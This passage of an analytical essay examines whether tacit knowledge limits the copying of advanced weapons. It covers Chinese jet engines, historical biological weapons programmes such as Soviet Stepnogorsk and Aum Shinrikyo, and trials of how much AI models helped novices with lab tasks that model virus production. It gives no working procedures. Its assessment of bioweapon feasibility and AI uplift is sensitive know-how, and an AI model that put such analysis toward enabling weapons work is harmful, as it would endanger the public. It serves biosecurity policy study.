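Much of the 2019 case rested on engines, and China's position has improved. In January 2011, China had not begun serial production of its WS-10 fighter engine, although it had claimed a few years earlier to have mastered the engine's development, according to a paper from the IGCC (2011), a research institute at the University of California. In November 2018, three of the four J-20s performing at the Zhuhai air show had Russian engines. A version with Chinese engines appeared at the same show in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*). The WS-10C has since become the main engine for production J-20s. The J-15, a carrier fighter that Gilli and Gilli used as an example of failure, now has a variant with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили*).

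It is still unclear whether the more powerful WS-15, the engine intended for the J-20, is in regular use. A prototype reportedly flew with two of them in 2023, but the upgraded J-20As rehearsing at Zhuhai on 4 December 2026 had WS-10-series engines (Newdick 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The WS-15 may have problems, or the air force may find the later WS-10s good enough. A commentator quoted by Li said that the J-20's domestic engines already let it sustain supersonic speed, while Newdick describes sustained supersonic flight without afterburners as something the WS-15 is supposed to make possible.

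Civil engines are further behind. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers since 2023 on imported LEAP-1C engines. *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (Yu, 2026) reports that the planned Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has passed most of its certification tests and may be certified in 2027 or 2028. The tests include icing, bird strikes and water ingestion. The C919 will then need new approval with that engine, because changing engines affects the loads on the structure, the airflow over the wing and the flight controls. Inspectors also have to check that the factory can maintain quality in volume production. China has a strong reason to develop its own engine, because the United States temporarily suspended engine exports during the 2025 trade dispute.

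Engineers at China's main engine maker are still developing better single-crystal superalloys, a critical engine material, according to People's Daily's *China pushes superalloy R&D for aircraft engines* (2026). Japi (2026) judges in *Why Jet Engines Aren't "Made In China"* that about fifty years of effort have failed to bring China level with the West. That is compatible with China making engines good enough for a large fighter fleet. An analyst writing for the Lowy Institute thinks outsiders have generally underestimated the pace of Chinese military modernisation, and cites photographs from December 2024 of two new "sixth generation" fighters. Photographs of an airframe reveal little about its engines or software, but these are some evidence that China is still making progress.

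### Complexity or time

The Tu-4 took two years and the J-20 twenty, but the difference can't simply be put down to complexity, because the two periods measure different things. Tupolev's team had three nearly intact aircraft to examine, a design that no longer changed and a suitable engine. China had files and the wreck of an older stealth aircraft, lacked a good engine and was trying to match the best fighter in the world. A fairer comparison is how long after the original each copy was in service. The J-20 was in service twelve years after the F-22, and the Tu-4 at most six years after the B-29 first saw combat. The gap had grown, but by far less than a factor of ten.

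Two other cases in Gilli and Gilli help separate the effects of complexity and experience. In 2017 the US Air Force studied restarting production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, and estimated the cost at $10 billion, a quarter of the procurement cost of 194 aircraft. The aircraft was still as complex, but the country had designed and built it only a few years earlier. Copying its own product would have been expensive but feasible. In Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, general industrial strength did not make up for a shortage of experience with fighters. The country was rich, led the world in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades, yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the American F-16 on which it was based and cost at least twice as much.

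Time matters mainly because it lets teams and suppliers gain experience, and they seem to need more experience when the product is more complex. In 1906 Germany had little more than a decade's practice at building warships and still caught up in three to five years. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and was not mass-producing the WS-10 in 2011. The countries and products are too different for a precise comparison, but time alone does not explain the contrast. China's record since 2011 is also evidence against the claim that complexity makes copying impossible. Libya bought components but had no organisation that could use them, whereas China kept such an organisation going through decades of failure.

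A sample or a set of plans saves much of the work of deciding what to build. But Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen designs may be out of date or hard to understand, and may not explain how to make certain materials or fit the parts together. Even a perfect component can corrode because of the metal next to it. An opinion piece in Asia Times argues that China also has a gap in testing, because it can measure how little radar energy its aircraft reflect but has no proven foreign stealth aircraft to test its radars against. Using the aircraft well takes further skill. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis concluding that China has concentrated on the technology and missed how American forces combine stealth with the rest of an air campaign. That analysis comes from a rival air force, so it is unlikely to be neutral.

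Gilli and Gilli thought artificial intelligence would not change much, since it could complement human creativity and intuition but not replace them. Part of their evidence was that computer-aided design had failed to predict a problem with the F/A-18 fighter and had given little help in solving it. That is poor evidence about current AI models, which might well spot a fault that the older software missed. But the F/A-18's makers needed extensive ground and flight tests to solve the problem, and anyone copying such a fighter would still need aircraft, test sites and pilots for such tests, even with an excellent AI adviser.

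## Biological weapons programmes before AI, and the dispute over what held them back

Biological weapons don't need enriched uranium or an aircraft industry. Most of the equipment for growing microbes has ordinary medical or industrial uses, and a programme can buy it commercially. If these weapons are still hard to make, the difficulty probably lies in skill and organisation. That makes biology the best place to look for projects held back only by a lack of tacit knowledge.

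Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks that only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and that even their success was limited (Hear This Idea podcast, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*). Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known efforts outside governments to make and spread an airborne weapon, one by a Japanese cult and the other the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001.

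### From a Russian institute to Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union ran much of its secret programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The defence ministry paid for it and a lieutenant general headed it, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. One of its main sites was a production base at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan.

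Stepnogorsk had to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. Its staff received extensive protocols and samples of the agent but could not make the weapon from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, writes that they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Stepnogorsk took five years to achieve production. About three of those years seem to have been spent adapting the process to its equipment, staff and local conditions after the team had helped, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The same problem arose when a Soviet smallpox weapon moved from its designers to a production site.

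The laser builders of the 1970s also needed contact with people who had already succeeded. Such contact was necessary at Stepnogorsk, but most of the work remained to be done.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews with former weapons scientists include two other similar figures. Vector, a Soviet facility founded in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists from Novosibirsk, who took about five years to learn weapons work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough.

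These figures come largely from people recalling their own careers, who may have overrated what they knew, as the nuclear designers may have. They also reflect the Soviet system. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself describes rigid planning, shortages, political interference and faked results, any of which could have slowed a factory whose staff knew exactly what to do. Stepnogorsk did eventually succeed, and the five years it took are good evidence for the weak form of the bottleneck thesis. They support the strong form only if the people involved are less patient than the Soviet state. A small group might well be less patient, but it also wouldn't need a factory.

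### A cult with money and graduates

Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic sect in Japan, set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and began with biological weapons. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* puts the sect's wealth at about $1 billion and lists doctors, engineers and microbiologists among its specialists. In 1990 members released what they believed was botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament, but it was harmless and nobody noticed. By 1992 the group had moved on to anthrax, which it released over a neighbourhood in 1993. Residents complained of the smell, and some pets and birds died, but The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* records no human injuries.

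The group had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

This comparison is unusually useful because the same organisation, with the same leader, money and need for secrecy, failed at biological weapons but succeeded at chemical ones. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the most thorough study of the group, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which drew on extensive interviews with members, some of them on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig explained the difference by saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas an appropriately trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security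 Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

The words "appropriately trained" matter because, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, nobody in Aum's biological programme had experience relevant to the agents it had chosen, although its head may have trained in some other area of biology. If the chemists were better prepared for their task than the biologists, the contrast reflects who joined the cult as well as how the two sciences differ. The biologists also lost most of what they had learned by switching from one agent to another, and lost more when they moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid detection.

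A reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera that Aum was a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. This is a fair objection to generalising from one group. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably answer that secret programmes tend to produce incompetence because their leaders appoint people they trust. Iraq replaced capable scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme. But her interviewer pointed out that the next group might happen to have a good manager, and the history of five programmes does not rule that out.

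It is also hard to know what Aum would have achieved if it had kept working on biological weapons. Bleek found that repeated failure did not stop the group from wanting them, but it had another way to kill people and used that instead. The record of failed biological programmes therefore partly reflects the availability of easier weapons.

### Skills held by people, teams and places

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes and finds that results rarely matched the money spent. In a passage that Adalja (2015) quotes in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, she ranks expertise and the conditions in which scientists work as much greater obstacles than getting materials, documents or equipment.

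She argues that skill is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. A person may not even know that a particular physical habit is making the experiment work. Some skill belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. More is held in an organisation's routines, which also determine whether people who have solved a problem ever meet the people who are stuck on it. No individual can have all of this skill, so in her view a lone expert is much less dangerous than a group that has worked together.

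This led her to question a policy she had thought sensible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not go to work for Iran or North Korea. She came to believe that where the know-how belonged to teams, keeping them together also preserved their ability to make weapons.

Success can also depend on where the work is done. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a young Belgian researcher who spent about a year in a New York laboratory learning one preparation for a published virus experiment. He eventually succeeded there but could not repeat it after returning to Belgium. His colleagues suspected the water but never established why. These were legitimate scientists with no reason to hide anything, so the example is better evidence about biology than the Soviet cases are.

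Secrecy makes all this harder. A covert programme divides its staff, limits what each of them knows and may have to move or destroy its stocks when inspectors or police come near. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants inspections added to the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. She thinks inspections would disrupt a programme even if inspectors never found it.

Finally, she insists that an agent becomes a weapon only after someone has processed it, made enough of it and found a way to spread it without destroying it, and each stage needs different skills. Both superpowers sometimes lost whole batches to contamination. Soon after the 2001 letters, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy, but when she asked him to go through the stages one at a time, he named something else they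 would need to know at each stage, and by the end he had changed his mind. Veterans of the American programme reacted the same way. This shows that experts forget how much they know, but anyone asked to list requirements will usually find some, and people who built military weapons may list things that a terrorist could skip.

The letters, which killed five people, are the obvious counter-example, as Adalja notes. But the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory. If so, the attacker already had the skills that Aum lacked, and the case fits her argument fairly well.

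In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Vogel also studied a Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, and concluded that a militarily useful weapon takes more than money, recipes, equipment and buildings. In later work, she argues that analysts keep overlooking this because they habitually assess technology apart from the people who use it. In 2014, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argued that members of the Biological Weapons Convention pay too little attention to tacit knowledge and so misjudge which new technologies are dangerous. Their argument had some effect, since the American delegation submitted a paper on tacit knowledge to a meeting of the members in 2015.

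### What counts as a weapon

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist and sympathetic reviewer, made the most damaging criticism of *Barriers to Bioweapons*. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), he complained that the book never states clearly when a programme has succeeded. His example was Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility in 1979. He wrote that the leak might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by the book's account the Soviet Union still had no proper anthrax weapon. Hymans inferred that it may be easier to cause mass death than to build a battlefield weapon, which has to hit a chosen target, work predictably and spare friendly troops.

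Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she had defined a working weapon in a footnote as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development, and Stepnogorsk completed the production process only in the early 1980s. She had left out the Rajneeshees, a religious group that contaminated food in Oregon in 1984, because they attempted only local harm.

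Her definition suits a study of national arsenals but is less suitable for judging what a terrorist might do, because it classes some lethal attacks as failures. Hymans noted that South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, supplied poisons that death squads used extensively. Still, the Sverdlovsk leak doesn't show that a small group could do the same, because the anthrax came from a large military plant with decades of state research behind it.

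Hymans also asked how such a badly run Soviet programme had achieved anything. He suggested that its size and fragmentation may have protected its scientists from Moscow, whereas Iraq's smaller staff had no such protection from their own government. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that some Soviet directors and politicians had worked around the system. Both explanations are plausible. There are only five programmes to compare, and they differed in wealth, politics, secrecy and scientific tradition, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from missing know-how and how much from bad management.

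### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

The AI debate has revived this dispute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They think AI companies also make this mistake in their safety assessments.

Brent and McKelvey begin with a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb. Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia summarises the case in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026). The attacker had no real scientific training. He learned from the internet, made a series of difficult chemical preparations, solved unexpected problems and took the project from idea to attack. Brent and McKelvey judge that his chemistry was more complex than the laboratory work needed to handle animal viruses.

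They also point to scientists' past efforts to write down how to produce contagious viruses. From the two examples they derive a set of "elements of success" for technical projects, each of which a language model can describe in words. They report that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance in conversation for recovering a live virus, and they conclude that existing models could guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. Those models are now two years old and their successors are far more capable, so the part of the argument about what models can put into words has probably become stronger.

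Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They object to treating all laboratory skills as a single barrier, and rank skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them. They and four colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have about sixty years of laboratory experience between them.

| Skill | Time to learn |
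|---|---|
| Routine manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but they say the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, which training materials cover well and which often leave room for mistakes. They point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer organisms, and that some teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

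The ranking is a clear improvement on arguing about tacit knowledge in general. It also gives rough learning times for somatic knowledge and suggests that much of it is quick to learn. But these times are estimates by experienced people, and the veterans Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed were experienced too. Students also learn in working laboratories with teachers and suppliers, none of which a secret group can count on. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. Outsiders can't easily check that claim, because spelling out the route would be dangerous.

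Aum does not fit this view well. The group had about three years, far longer than the table gives for learning basic techniques and recognising common failures, yet more than once it released harmless material without realising it was harmless. It may have chosen an unnecessarily hard route or been exceptionally careless. If neither is true, it lacked something from the lower half of the table.

### From explosives to viruses

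The Norwegian case refutes the claim that complicated hands-on work always needs a teacher, but it doesn't show that skill is unnecessary. According to Turner's summary, written instructions were not enough, and the attacker had to choose between alternatives and deal repeatedly with failure. He acquired the know-how by practising alone. The lack of a mentor therefore can't be relied on to stop an attack, but the case doesn't show how long the practice takes or how many people would get through it. Brent and McKelvey picked a man who had succeeded, and an unknown number of others may have tried something similar and given up.

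The inference from his chemistry to biology is weaker. Even if his work was more complex than virus work, complexity is only one of the things that make a task hard to learn alone. Learning is easier when the same action gives the same result each time and mistakes show up quickly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main point about living material is that it often offers neither. A new batch of supplies can spoil a procedure that worked last month, and the experimenter may not find out for weeks. A self-taught worker would face a problem like that of the laser builders, who could not tell which part of a dead laser was at fault. Aum's record is the only direct comparison of chemical and biological work within one group, and it goes against the inference, though the comparison is rough.

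The argument from documented virus work shows that much of the necessary knowledge can be written down. Collins would call this knowledge relational. But the people who wrote and used those documents were mostly trained scientists, and the Belgian researcher's year in New York suggests that even trained scientists can fail. A conversation with a model tests what the model can explain, but the user still has to do the laboratory work.

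Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI cannot close this gap, because beginners cannot tell good advice from bad, and even perfect instructions would not give them hands-on skill. But beginners have less need to judge advice as it gets better. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models often gave beginners wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial, so tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding the beginners back. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that a machine could ever learn to recognise healthy cells by sight, as experienced biologists do. That seems a weak point to rely on, because AI systems are good at learning to classify images from examples.

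Machines may also remove the need for some of the practice. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run it. The user needs less skill as a result. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. For now, AutoDNA mostly shifts the need for expertise from the user to the laboratory's owner, who can refuse a request.

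### Different facts and different outcomes

The two sides disagree about some facts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites research in which scientists needed several months to a year of working side by side to pass on skills they could not put into words. Jia and colleagues think a beginner can learn the basic techniques in weeks. Both could be right about different skills, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley admits that nobody can reliably measure how long a given skill takes to learn. She also holds that experience with one organism helps little with another, while the SecureBio ranking treats the basic techniques as general. Experiments in which beginners work with harmless organisms could settle much of this disagreement.

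Much of the remaining dispute arises because the two sides fear different threats. A state arsenal has to last in storage, work reliably and meet an army's requirements, which takes large-scale production and years of testing. A single release by someone who does not care exactly whom it harms needs much less. Brent and McKelvey are mainly concerned with contagious viruses, which could spread well beyond the place of release, so the troubles of a Soviet anthrax factory are of little use in judging that threat. There is fairly strong historical evidence that missing know-how slows state programmes by years. The evidence on small groups is thin, since it comes mostly from Aum, and there is no comparable programme to learn from for a single release of a contagious agent.

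The rarity of attacks cannot fill that gap, because it could mean either that few people are able to carry one out or that few of those who are able want to. The SecureBio figures make the second explanation more plausible than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley allows. American universities would produce about 1.3 million biology graduates in a decade at 131,500 a year. If one person in a million wanted to carry out such an attack, about one of those graduates would want to. If AI gave the same ability to a hundred million people who never studied biology, about a hundred of them would want to. The one-in-a-million rate and the hundred million people are invented, but the calculation shows why the argument is mostly about beginners, even though an expert is more likely to succeed.

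Beliefs about how hard biological weapons are to make can also affect who wants to try. Philip Egert, another reviewer in the roundtable, quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that the group became interested in the weapons because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. Aum's leader came to suspect that such statements were meant to trick terrorists into wasting their time.

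## The 2025 laboratory trial: novices with and without AI

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether AI helped beginners do hands-on work in a laboratory, using low-risk materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the trial, which was the largest of its kind at the time of publication. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests.

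Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all. They had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Staff told them what a successful result would look like but not how to get one. Nobody showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers blocked email and chat for everyone and, for the internet group, every AI tool they knew of. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

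Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as the share of people who completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together, these three core tasks model making a virus from scratch.

### Results

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The ratio in the table is the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's, so a ratio above 1 means the AI group had the higher success rate. The range after it is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the set of true ratios that fit the data.

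| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

If AI made no difference, chance would produce a core result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759). The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the AI group's about 6% of the time (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the lead was larger, 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). One borderline result is weak evidence when several tasks were tested without correcting for multiple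 comparisons. But the AI users who succeeded also needed fewer attempts, and half of the AI group had passed by day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. AI seems likely to have given a modest benefit in cell culture.

AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. An early lead carries forward, because someone who never starts a task also misses every later step, so these 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be. A statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem and still gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

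The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure, but it is probably still the best single summary of how mid-2025 models affected these beginners' success.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys sterile technique or the look of healthy cells better than text does. Visitors to the laser laboratories also benefited from seeing the work done. Video now gives some of that benefit to anyone with an internet connection, which raises the baseline against which AI's contribution should be measured.

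Cell culture was also easier than its reputation suggests. Biologists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. The number of weeks they took agrees fairly well with the SecureBio ranking.

### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people finished the core tasks, and two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's summary for general readers, likewise says that one or two lucky participants could have changed which group came out ahead. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI helped or hurt on the main measure. It can limit how large the effect might be, but those limits depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

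Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish, a gain of 15 percentage points. That gain was clearly too high, since the 95% interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the AI group. The forecasters also badly overestimated how many beginners would finish. They may still have been right about how much AI helps in relative terms, because they expected it to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

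The relative figure could matter more for public safety. If AI doubled the share of capable beginners from 6% to 12%, it would double the number of capable people in any large population. A trial of this size would probably miss that effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

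Much larger effects are easier to rule out. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. Mid-2025 models gave these participants far less than a fivefold uplift.

Participants also did very unevenly, which the averages don't show. They had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the people who finished the core tasks are those who succeeded at both cloning and virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about two people in each group would have managed both, but four did in one group and five in the other. This suggests that ability carried over from task to task, though the numbers are tiny. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test also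 predicted success at cell culture, but earlier biology experience did not. The participants, mostly undergraduates, averaged about 115 on that test, where the norm is 100, so they were fairly able.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Some commentators took the result as proof that tacit knowledge was the barrier, while others thought the models had not been good enough. Success rates cannot show which explanation is right, because beginners fail whether they have a poor plan or poor hands-on technique.

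Molecular cloning offers a way to separate the two because it begins with a problem that people can solve at a desk. Participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set and a suitable method for combining them, which takes knowledge and care but no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often got this wrong. By their count, though, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, and only 12 went on to complete the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

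A November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND found that this count was misleading. Many participants had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The team read the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their final attempt. Twenty-seven of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right materials with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

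Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan, which corrects the original account. But 41% may not be a fair measure of beginners' manual skill, because, as Rodriguez and colleagues concede, nobody can know how those 31 would have done with a good plan.

The 29 were not a random sample, because people who asked the model better questions, or noticed when an answer did not fit the task, were more likely to end up with a workable plan. They were probably also more careful at the bench. If all 31 others had received a sound plan and still failed, the success rate among the 60 would have stayed at 20%. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. The success rate with a sound plan for everyone would probably have been between 20% and 41%, and the 29's likely advantage at the bench is a reason to doubt the top of that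 range.

Counting only the final attempt misclassifies some failures in both directions. A participant who began with the right materials, failed through poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones would count as a planning failure. One who found the right plan in the last week and ran out of time would count as a failure at the bench.

Even by the favourable figure, 17 people with a workable plan still failed. They may have lacked skill or time, or received bad advice about a later step. Cloning was also only one obstacle. Fourteen AI users succeeded at virus production, but ten of them did not complete the full core sequence because they had not completed cloning. If all ten had started from a sound plan and 41% of them had then succeeded, about four more people would have finished, making eight of 77, or 10%. If all ten had succeeded, the figure would have been 18%. These rough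 estimates hold everything else fixed, but they suggest that correcting this one mistake could have doubled or even tripled the AI group's success rate, though more than four in five beginners would still have failed.

The internet group had to solve the same planning problem without AI, and 14 of its 76 members completed the task. The mid-2025 models therefore gave no visible advantage in planning, the part of the work that should have suited them best. Beginners who followed a confidently worded wrong answer may have lost time they would otherwise have spent reading.

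### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

An earlier and much smaller experiment shows another kind of bad advice. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a three-day exercise in getting harmless bacteria to produce a protein. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

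On the first attempt, three of the five AI users completed all three days, compared with one of the five people without AI. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test failed to confirm the protein for one person in each group, which left three confirmed successes with AI and two without. With groups this small, chance alone would give the AI group a first-attempt lead of that size about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues do not claim statistical significance and think studies like theirs should focus on how AI changes what people do.

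In the pilot, experts in the room also offered brief help to anyone who got stuck. This probably narrowed the gap between the groups, and it makes the pilot a poor test of how well novices work alone.

The team's observations are more useful than the scores. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers also found the voice and interruptions distracting and went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to stop the references to nonexistent buttons, but its answers were so long that sorting through them slowed the work.

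A model cannot look up which machine is on a particular lab bench. A colleague would know, and the user could often supply this information with a photograph, but 40% of the AI group in Active Site's trial never uploaded an image. Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, did not clearly do better at cell culture, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks among participants who had AI, while belief that AI would have helped rose among those who did not.

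Some of the shortfall may therefore have come from the way novices used the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a computer-based study with models from the same period, found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. Practice with the models could remedy that, as could models that require less skilful questions.

### How far the result applies to 2026 models

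Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the consequential mistakes they identified, and that they handle badly written questions much better than mid-2025 models did. A beginner today should therefore get a workable cloning plan more often. Findings about older language models often don't hold for newer ones. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on newer models and classed 44% as expired and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about things that older models couldn't do but newer ones can.

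The trial's findings about AI models are therefore likely to be out of date, but its findings about people should last longer. In particular, the internet group's results remain a good baseline for what untaught beginners can do, because they do not depend on any AI model and nobody had a comparable figure before 2025.

A trial with 2026 models would show how much their better advice improves what novices can do in the laboratory, but none seems to have reported results yet. Luca Righetti, one of the 2025 trial's senior authors, explained why such trials are slow to appear in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti thinks staff are scarcer than money, and wants trials about every six months. The 2025 baseline would make a future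 result, such as a gain of around 15 percentage points, much easier to interpret.

Until then, the best guess is that 2026 models would help beginners more than the 2025 models did, but nobody has measured how much more. The reanalysis gives some idea of the increase for one task, but not for virus production, where fewer than one in five AI users succeeded and the causes of failure may be quite different.

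### What the trial supplied and what it withheld

Participants did not have to acquire any complementary assets. Active Site gave them:

- a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials,
- safety training and continuous supervision by safety officers,
- hourly pay, with a bonus for completing the study,
- checks on their work, in some cases with results within a day,
- a legal project that they had no need to hide.

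The checks may have mattered as much as the equipment, because they let these beginners find out that they had failed and try again. Aum Shinrikyo had not noticed that its material was harmless. The researchers also divided the work into separate tasks and provided the starting materials for each, so a mistake in cloning did not spoil virus production later. The virus cannot replicate naturally, and Active Site says it is generally simpler to make than influenza. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had given people too little material to reach the original one. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that anyone could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project alone.

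All of this made the trial easier than a secret project would be, but other conditions made it harder. Participants had no teacher or colleagues, and they could read online forums but not post questions. They could not study the tasks at home or use their assigned tools outside the sessions. Someone with a serious purpose could take a course, practise for a year or recruit a biology student. Righetti accepts that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate the effect of AI outside the laboratory.

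The time limit probably held people back a lot. It took until day 45 of the 58-day trial for half of the internet group to pass cell culture, which left less than two weeks for virus production. The AI group reached the same point two weeks earlier, which may partly explain why more of its members produced the virus. For some participants, then, the missing skill only delayed the work past the end of the trial. A longer trial would show how many of the other 144 participants could have finished.

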